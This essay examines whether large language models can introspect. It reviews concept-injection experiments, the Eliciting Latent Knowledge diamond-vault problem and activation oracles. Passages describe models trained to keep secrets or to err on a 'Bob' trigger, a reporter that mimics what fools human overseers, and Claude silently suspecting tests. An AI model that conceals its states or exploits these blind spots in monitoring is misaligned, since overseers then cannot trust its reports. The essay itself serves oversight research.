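*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software draws each token. This counts as introspection on a lightweight definition. Song and colleagues repeated the exercise at a range of temperatures. The model generally reported a high temperature when they asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature when they asked for a "factual" one. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could judge the temperature just as accurately.

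The result makes sense because the software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the setting can affect later activations only through the tokens that the software draws. A model could in principle still do better than an outsider by detecting that many of the drawn tokens were ones it had given low scores, but Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar weakness in experiments that seem to test directly whether a model can read its own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They gave each description one of two labels, depending on where the model's activations for it lay along a chosen direction. After seeing labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new descriptions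 well above chance. But if the direction separates good actions from bad ones, the model can get the labels right just by judging the actions, without reading its activations.

Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels before they computed the direction, so the direction no longer matched anything the descriptions had in common. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. They also looked at the directions along which the activations vary most. For these, they trained a simple classifier that used only the vectors for the input tokens, before the first layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

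The model may have failed with the shuffled labels because it had too few examples. Each of its activations is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and learning an arbitrary direction in a space that large can take thousands of examples, even for someone who can read every activation. The classifier is better evidence, because it shows that the original task can be done well without the model's later activations.

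Another experiment asked models to predict how strongly they held two conflicting beliefs: a fact from training, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and a false claim in the prompt, such as that it is Rome. The experimenters measured the strength of each belief from the model's activations and sorted it into three levels. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46 percent of the time for the fact and 54 percent for the false claim. Classifiers that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", or their equivalents, scored 50 and 55 percent. Gemma 3 27B scored 48 and 42 percent, and the classifiers for it scored 57 and 50 percent. The comparison favors the classifiers, which trained on up to 450 examples while the models saw 30. The results still show that much of the answer can be predicted from the two names, perhaps because they reveal how well known the places are.

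An outsider's ability to identify a model's internal state doesn't prove that the model lacks access to it. Someone who sees a woman shivering may know as well as she does that she feels cold, and she may still know it by feeling it. But if the observer can also tell, her correct answer isn't evidence that she has a way of knowing that the observer lacks. To get such evidence, an experimenter has to change the state without changing anything an outsider can see.

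### Changing the state but not the text

*Latent Introspection* did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers. The researchers injected one of nine concepts into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the opening of a conversation. They had written the opening in advance, including the model's reply, and they stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected one. The text before the model's answer was therefore the same with and without an injection, so anyone who saw only that text would have had to guess whether there had been one. Any difference in the model's answer had to come from vectors that attention carried forward from the earlier tokens.

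When the researchers only described the set-up and asked, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones, along with the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, the model's sensitivity rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the added text did more than raise the model's overall tendency to say "yes".

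The model's activations reflected the injections even when it answered that there were none. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the vector at an intermediate layer to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. With an injection, the probability of "yes" began to climb at about layer 48, came close to 100 percent around layer 60, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

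*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports the same pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials with no injection. Injections lowered that ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the effect.

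Margins for error don't explain the denials either. The injections into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were equally strong with and without the document, so they were no closer to the boundary when the model missed nearly all of them than when it detected about 40 percent. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, that its training text rarely depicts AI systems with such abilities, or that it answers "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. They didn't test these explanations. The first fits the earlier finding that Gemma3-27B detected far more injections after researchers removed a direction linked to refusing requests.

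This result may give some support to an accessibilist who requires access only on suitable prompting. The document was the same on every trial, so it can't have supplied the answer. But it is doubtful that the model did better because it had learned something true about itself. With the same document, accuracy was 84 percent when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, and 70 percent when it described the injection correctly. (Accuracy here gives equal weight to conversations with and without an injection.) When the researchers asked only the vague question of whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than any real document, also producing 84 percent accuracy.

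The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, because the model began to report injections in 97 percent of the conversations that had none. A prompt that uncovers a suppressed report in one model can therefore produce baseless reports in another, and a user who saw only the answers could not tell which had happened.

### Noticing that something is odd

Detecting an injection is a limited achievement if the model can't identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tested both abilities with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 injection-free trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 percent. The models named the right concept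 much less often, in at most 13.9 percent of replies for Qwen and 12.9 percent for Llama.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 percent of Llama's. Most of the wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. A model with partial access to the content should make related mistakes, such as guessing "river" when the concept was "ocean".

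The researchers think that the correct guesses also came from somewhere other than detection. In their main experiment, the injection continued while the model was writing, and an injection of "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about oceans whether or not it has recognized anything. Three further results support this explanation:

- When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the concept much less often.
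- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply on average, while its correct guesses came later, after about 43 words at one layer.
- When the researchers put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, correct naming improved more than detection did at every layer. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent.

They compare the models to people in a well-known psychological account by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In their version, a person really notices that something unusual has happened in her thinking, then makes up a plausible story about what it was.

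*Latent Introspection* contains evidence that correct self-reports can show access to internal states. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of the nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked for the number of the injected one. The injection had already stopped, and a leftover tendency to write a word such as "death" would not help the model pick the right number. Reading the answer at layer 62, they recovered up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time. With the best prompt, the reading was correct 99.9 percent of the time for programming and 89 percent for death, but it was never correct for cats or bread.

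These figures need careful interpretation because some answers had high probabilities whichever concept was injected. With the document about how transformers work, the answer "programming" had a probability of 99.7 percent when programming was injected, but averaged 43 percent across all nine concepts. If each concept was equally likely to be injected, an answer of "programming" would be right only about one time in four.

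The two groups also partly agree on what the readings mean. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* objects that an injected pattern can persist in the activations, where researchers can find it, without the model recognizing it. *Latent Introspection* accepts this. With the prompt that made the concept easiest to read, the model detected injections no better than chance. So the content is available in the model at later tokens, but we don't yet know whether the model can use it to report on itself.

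### Reports about someone else

If the state changes while the text stays fixed, clues in the text can't explain a correct report of the change. But an injection might still cause the right answer by a path that doesn't run through the state, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. In the simplest example, the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that results from open models don't rule this out.

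*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes a more specific bias. The researchers injected concepts into Qwen while asking whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself. Under one of the more effective injections, it also said "yes" 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of these other questions, but only at some layers.

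The researchers first took the gap between Qwen's reports about itself and its reports about another model as a sign of direct access, but they lost confidence in this after a further test. Their prompt about the other model had been much longer, so they wrote equally long prompts that asked Qwen about itself. Qwen rarely reported injections in the early layers with these prompts either, which suggests that prompt length had produced the gap. When they shortened the prompt about the other model, Qwen said "yes" far more often, though still often less than it did about itself. They still think these models seem able to introspect, but the self-specific part of the effect is smaller and more fragile than it first appeared.

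### Tampering or an unusual prompt

Singh and colleagues point out an ambiguity in Lindsey's design. Each of his trials had either an injection or nothing unusual, so "someone has altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model could therefore pass the test by noticing only that its state was unusual.

To separate the two, they added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. At first, the models could answer only that there had been an injection or that nothing had happened. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had rarely given false alarms on ordinary trials, often reported an injection on the obsession trials. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed close to chance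 and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did well with two options and failed with three. The researchers tried several wordings, and each one that worked with two options failed with three.

How much this counts against access depends on which condition the model is supposed to know about. Whether someone has injected a concept is a fact about the cause of the model's state. The woman can know that she feels cold without knowing whether the cause is a fever or an open window. Singh and colleagues' results are good evidence that these models don't know when someone has injected a concept. They are much weaker evidence that the models can't tell when a concept is unusually active, because the obsession prompt may well make a concept unusually active too. *Latent Introspection* replies similarly that changing the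 prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses a prompt with an injection may be wrong about the source of its state and still have access to the state. The paper does not include its own test with obsession prompts.

The two groups also got different results from the same model. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. *Latent Introspection* found that its accuracy was 55 percent with a correct description of the injection and no document, but 79 to 94 percent with any of the five documents, including the filler text. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore succeed with another. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no effect when success required the model to both notice the injection and name the concept, but that result may also depend on the prompt.

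### Whether a model must represent its own state

Singh and colleagues require more than the ability to tell injections from unusual prompts. A model must have privileged access, and its report must come from a representation of its own state, which they call second-order computation. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, but nobody thinks a model introspects when it judges a film review to be positive. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is longer than some threshold. The rule could detect injections very reliably without monitoring the state as such, so accuracy alone can't show that a model does more than follow a rule like this.

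This demand differs from the safety requirements in Williamson's argument, because the rule's output could be true almost every time and we would still lack a reason to think that the printed sentence expresses any belief. Singh and colleagues' demand is one way to supply that reason, but they acknowledge that it belongs to a family of theories in which people know their own minds by representing their mental states. On Alex Byrne's theory, by contrast, someone finds out whether she believes that it will rain by considering whether it will rain. She looks at the evidence about the weather and needs no inner monitor.

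A model could know some things about itself in a similar way. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) defined introspection as gaining knowledge that comes from internal states and not from training data. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a model did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues observe that the first model may have run the computation it would use to act and then described the result. That would be privileged access, because the second model can't run the first one's computation, but it wouldn't require the first model to represent its own activations. Critics who demand second-order computation and researchers who claim only privileged access can therefore both be right about the same experiment. *Latent Introspection* explicitly claims only the weaker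 kind of introspection.

### Trying to change a state

If models can read their own states, they might also be able to adjust them. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a circle that grows as her brain activity gets closer to some pattern, and she learns to enlarge it without knowing what it measures. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, adapted this to language models by telling a model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score from 0 to 100, computed from its activations. The score might reflect, for example, positive sentiment in the activations, but the model didn't know this. Because the sentence never changed, the model couldn't raise its score by writing something more cheerful.

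Aoki and colleagues tested four models on three sets of sentences and measured activations at five depths in each network. In the sentiment test, positivity at the middle layer rose over the 50 turns when the score rewarded it, but also when the score rewarded negativity and when the score was random. Some comparisons showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and varied across models and sentence sets.

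The woman can know that she feels cold even if she cannot stop feeling cold by willing it, so failing to control a state does not show a failure to know it. The classifiers behind the scores were also right only 73.1 percent of the time on average, which makes the measurements rough. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models can detect their states. But it weakens an earlier claim by Ji-An and colleagues that models can control their activations through feedback, because in that experiment a model could succeed by writing text of the right kind. Lindsey found that Claude could change its activations when told to think about a concept, but there too the prompt named the target.

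### From injected states to ordinary ones

Most people who want honest self-reports from a model care about states that arise in ordinary use. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues reason that if models can detect injected concepts, they can presumably also access their naturally occurring activations. This doesn't follow if models mainly detect that something is odd. A model might do that without having access to its ordinary states, just as a driver can notice that her engine is misfiring without knowing how hot it normally runs.

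An exploratory test in *Latent Introspection* gives some reason to doubt that correct self-reports show access to internal states. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a normal model and a version that training had made broadly misaligned. Injecting this direction raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 2.0 percentage points when the question was about the model's state, and by 16.6 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers don't count this as detection. However, Lindsey reports that some Claude models could tell their own earlier outputs from words that a researcher had inserted as if the model had written them. They apparently did this by recalling what they had intended to say, which would be a state that nobody had injected.

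Shiller repeated the injection experiments and tested how far simpler explanations could account for the results. He also examined how a model's representation of itself as an AI without mental states leads it to deny having any. He concludes that complicating factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for introspection, although the question remains open. He thinks researchers with special access to the leading models now have to show that those models are different. Singh and colleagues had no such access to the Claude model that Lindsey studied, so they could not run their three-option test on it.

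## Whether models can be made to report what they represent

Developers had not trained most of the models in these experiments to describe their own states, but they could. The best-known argument for trying concerns knowledge that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows when nobody can tell whether the report is true.

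### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many possible plans, and a predictor works out what the security camera would show under each one. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system follows a plan they would approve of.

Suppose one plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The video looks fine, so people approve the plan. But the predictor worked out what the camera would show after a complicated series of events, so it must have represented the theft somewhere in its computation. In that sense it knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define "know", but they think cases like this one are clear enough without a definition.

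They consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language. People would train it on simple scenes in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in scenes they don't understand. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
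- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters disagree only when the video would fool people. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel any of the training scenes, training even favours the simulator, which copies their mistakes. Like a model that answers from clues in the text, the simulator gives the same answer whatever the predictor represents, as long as people can see the same things.

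Better training data helps only to a limited extent. For instance, someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scenes truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get some of these scenes wrong. One that imitates a tireless viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them all right but would still miss a trick based on physics no human understands.

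The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its report and later offered prizes for solutions. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its researchers could describe, for each strategy they had thought of, a case in which it would fail. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested current methods for tasks that people can't supervise. None did reliably well on all three of the realistic difficulties they set.

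### Questions that don't need an answer

Christiano and colleagues exempt borderline questions. A strategy fails by their standard only if the model understands a question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The case should also be a central example of something like tampering. For example, if an AI system assembled a strawberry from scratch, they wouldn't require the model to answer correctly whether it was really a strawberry.

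Williamson's argument applies to sharp boundaries too, so exempting ambiguous questions would not be enough to avoid it. Whether a diamond weighs at least 10 grams is a clear question, even if it weighs 10.0001 grams. But Christiano and colleagues also look for failures in which the right and wrong answers are very different. If the answers are estimates of a quantity, they should differ by much more than the uncertainty about it. This excludes the 10.0001-gram diamond, so their goal doesn't require luminosity.

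Their goal also doesn't require a model to know anything about itself, since the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, not whether the predictor represents it as being there. A direct translator would answer questions about the world, and its answers would tell people what the predictor represents. Byrne thinks people find out what they believe about the rain in much the same way, by considering the weather.

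### Three things to hope for

Someone who wants honest reports from a model could hope for any of these:

- **Complete reports:** the model correctly reports every state in every case.
- **Reports with a margin:** the model correctly reports every state, except in cases close to a boundary.
- **Reports on a list:** the model correctly reports a chosen set of important states.

Argument alone shows that a model can't be trained to report all its internal states. Training can narrow the range around a boundary where the model's reports are unreliable, but it can't make the model's answers change abruptly at every possible threshold. It also can't enable a standard transformer to report a change to its last layer that didn't affect the text.

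The anti-luminosity argument doesn't rule out reliable reports about cases outside a margin for error, but someone has to set the margin in advance. Otherwise, the claim that a model's reports are reliable outside its unreliable band is trivially true, even if the band covers every case. If a developer promises that reports will be right 95 percent of the time for states at least 1 unit from the boundary, an experiment can refute that. Experiments on models without special training have been discouraging so far. The models often denied strong injections that their activations registered, and a margin for error doesn't prevent such failures.

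A model might be trained to report only the states on a fixed list. If it has to be right in every case, a single gradual condition on the list, such as being more than 90 percent confident, makes this impossible. If it is allowed a margin for error, only experiments can show whether it succeeds. This is the most promising of the three hopes, because developers can collect training examples for each state on the list. But they have to know which states to list. The training that taught Gemma 2 9B to detect injections hardly worked for directions computed by an unfamiliar method, so a model trained on a list may give no useful report of a dangerous state that nobody listed.

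### When many cases lie near the line

A narrow unreliable band can do a lot of damage if the state is whether the model represents an action as harmful. Suppose a model represents harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and an action counts as harmful from 50 upwards. Its reports are always right below 48 and above 52, and wrong 30 percent of the time in between. If a planning system considers 1,000 actions spread evenly over the scale, 40 fall within the band and the model misreports about 12 of them, even though it is right almost 99 percent of the time overall.

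Now suppose that the more harmful actions are also more profitable, and that the planner picks the most profitable action that the model reports as harmless. Twenty of the actions lie between 50 and 52, and the model has a 30 percent chance of reporting each one as harmless. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reports all 20 as harmful is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. The planner therefore almost always chooses a harmful action, because picking the most profitable option favors the harmful actions that the model misreports.

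This hardly matters if an action at 51 is barely worse than one at 49, but it matters a great deal if something serious happens at the line, as when a dose becomes lethal or a test of a computer system becomes a break-in.

A cautious planner could ask whether the score is below 46 instead. If the reports on that question are unreliable only between 44 and 48, every action that passes is harmless, but the planner also rejects about 40 harmless actions. Christiano and colleagues expect this loss to be small for the questions they care about most. They argue that if it is even ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so nobody needs a precise answer. The loss is greater in chemotherapy, where a dose that works may be close to one that harms the patient.

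### Training models to describe themselves

Two studies from 2025 show that training can improve models' reports about how they reach their answers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much each feature counted for or against an option. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

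The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models couldn't answer from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't look back at their choices, which they had made in separate conversations. The reported weights correlated with the weights the researchers inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions of the models that had not learned the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

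Next, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. Training on all 100 characters also improved reports about 100 new ones, for whom the models relied on their own assumptions. These correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense may have helped in this last test, because the models' assumptions presumably reflect it.

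A correlation of 0.74 still allows many mistakes, even about whether a feature counts for or against an option. If the real and reported weights both followed bell curves centred on zero, the reports would be correct on this point about 77 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent at a correlation of 0.54. Most of the errors would involve weights near zero, the boundary between counting for and counting against.

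Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose low ceilings might also train it to say that it likes low ceilings, without the model ever examining how it decides. The trained preferences are also lasting tendencies, unlike a passing state such as an injected concept.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. They ran experiments on a model's internals to find the correct explanations, then trained several models to produce them. One task was to predict how that model's answer would change if the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. Another was to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect its answer.

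A trained copy of Qwen3-8B answered questions about Qwen3-8B exactly right 64 percent of the time when they concerned replaced activations and 83 percent when they concerned removed hints. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, answered the same questions about Qwen3-8B correctly 54 and 58 percent of the time. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right 5 and 9 percent of the time. So a model may have useful access to its own workings that it doesn't use until it is trained to.

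A third task suggests that the advantage comes from having activations similar to the target model's, which closely related models also have. The models had to describe what kind of text produces a given activation in Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored about 50 out of 100 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 49, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 34.

Li and colleagues trained only the copies, not the original model. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because one model is explaining another that started out identical to it.

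### Outside readers

If a separate model can do the explaining, the model under study doesn't have to report anything, which is useful when its own answers are false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read their activations, especially in the middle layers, usually still found the right answer.

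Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible tool for reading activations, described in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language as input. The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples, which included answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting the words before or after a given activation.

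They then tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models like these. But they are often wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they usually answer even when they have little evidence.

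An oracle can also answer correctly without reporting anything beyond the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that an oracle can use the activations to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from that. A user could have learned the same thing by reading the conversation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training oracles on questions about what a model would go on to write. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text so far but might be answerable from the activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

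People or other models still have to supply the correct answers for this kind of training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do most of the training without those answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a closer match. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that Claude sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

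Because the reward doesn't depend on what a human would believe, a reader has one less reason to become a human simulator. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true either, and descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only that the signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

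### Whether an outside reader escapes the argument

An oracle is itself a language model, and its answers change gradually with the activations it receives, so they too are unreliable over some range of activations.

Ordinary code can do better when the condition is that an activation lies at least a certain distance along a known direction. It can measure the distance and compare it with the threshold, and apart from rounding, its answer switches exactly at the boundary. An engineer could then know that the condition holds in a case where the model can't, which reverses Descartes's picture of the mind as the thing its owner knows best. But this works only for conditions that someone has defined in numbers. To find out whether a model represents an action as harmful, researchers first have to estimate which direction represents harm, and any error in the estimate puts the boundary in the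 wrong place.

A model and an oracle can be unreliable at different strengths. Suppose the question is again whether an injection has a strength of at least 4. The model leans towards "yes" and is unreliable from 1.06 to 4, while the oracle leans towards "no" and is unreliable from 4 to 6.94. They both answer "yes" on at most 5 percent of runs when the strength is below 4, and both answer "no" on at most 5 percent when it is above 4. If they disagree, the strength is probably near 4.

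A user who asks both can therefore identify many of the doubtful cases, but can't resolve them. At strengths of 3.99 and 4.01, the model and the oracle disagree almost equally often, so the user can't tell from their answers which side of the boundary the injection is on. Any fixed rule for combining their answers produces another reader whose answers change gradually, so the argument applies to it too.

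Outside readers can also fail far from any boundary. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that, after further training related to a particular concept, failed to name that concept even though it was present in the activations. They were usually confident in their wrong answers. An oracle without the further training could still find the concept, so a second reader can detect a concept that the first misses. A second reader helps less if both answer from the nearby text, because the same misleading text would then lead both to wrong answers.

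### Probabilities instead of yes or no

A model could also report a probability, such as 0.6, instead of answering "yes" or "no". Bauer and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers can hide much of what an oracle has picked up. They asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic (telling a user what they wanted to hear). The oracle was right only 50 percent of the time, because it tended to answer "no" whatever the question. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the sycophantic cases from the others quite well (AUROC 0.83).

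Numerical reports also avoid part of the problem with boundaries. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a number can rise smoothly with the quantity it describes and stay accurate throughout. A model that reported an injection's strength as 3.9 or 4.1 would not need to change its answer abruptly at 4, although a small error could still put the reported number on the wrong side of 4.

Graded reports also let users ignore doubtful cases. In another test, Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy was 46.6 percent without this rule and 94.3 percent among accepted answers, but only 19.4 percent of the items had an accepted answer. The rule would also accept wrong answers that an oracle gave consistently because of a blind spot.

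The original difficulty returns when someone asks whether the model's confidence is at least 0.6. A model can gradually enter and leave that condition too, so it may report 0.6 when its confidence is 0.58. It could add that it is 90 percent sure its confidence is at least 0.6, but this second confidence also varies by degrees, so the same question arises about it. However many levels of confidence the model reports, some of its reports will be unreliable near a boundary.

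In practice, a user may need only the probability that the model reports. If the diamond is safe in 60 percent of the cases where a model reports a probability of 0.6, the figure is useful whether or not the model knows how confident it is. But checking this requires knowing where the diamond was in each case. A human simulator could pass the check on every scene that people understand and still report a probability of 0.99 that a stolen diamond is in the vault in a scene they don't understand.
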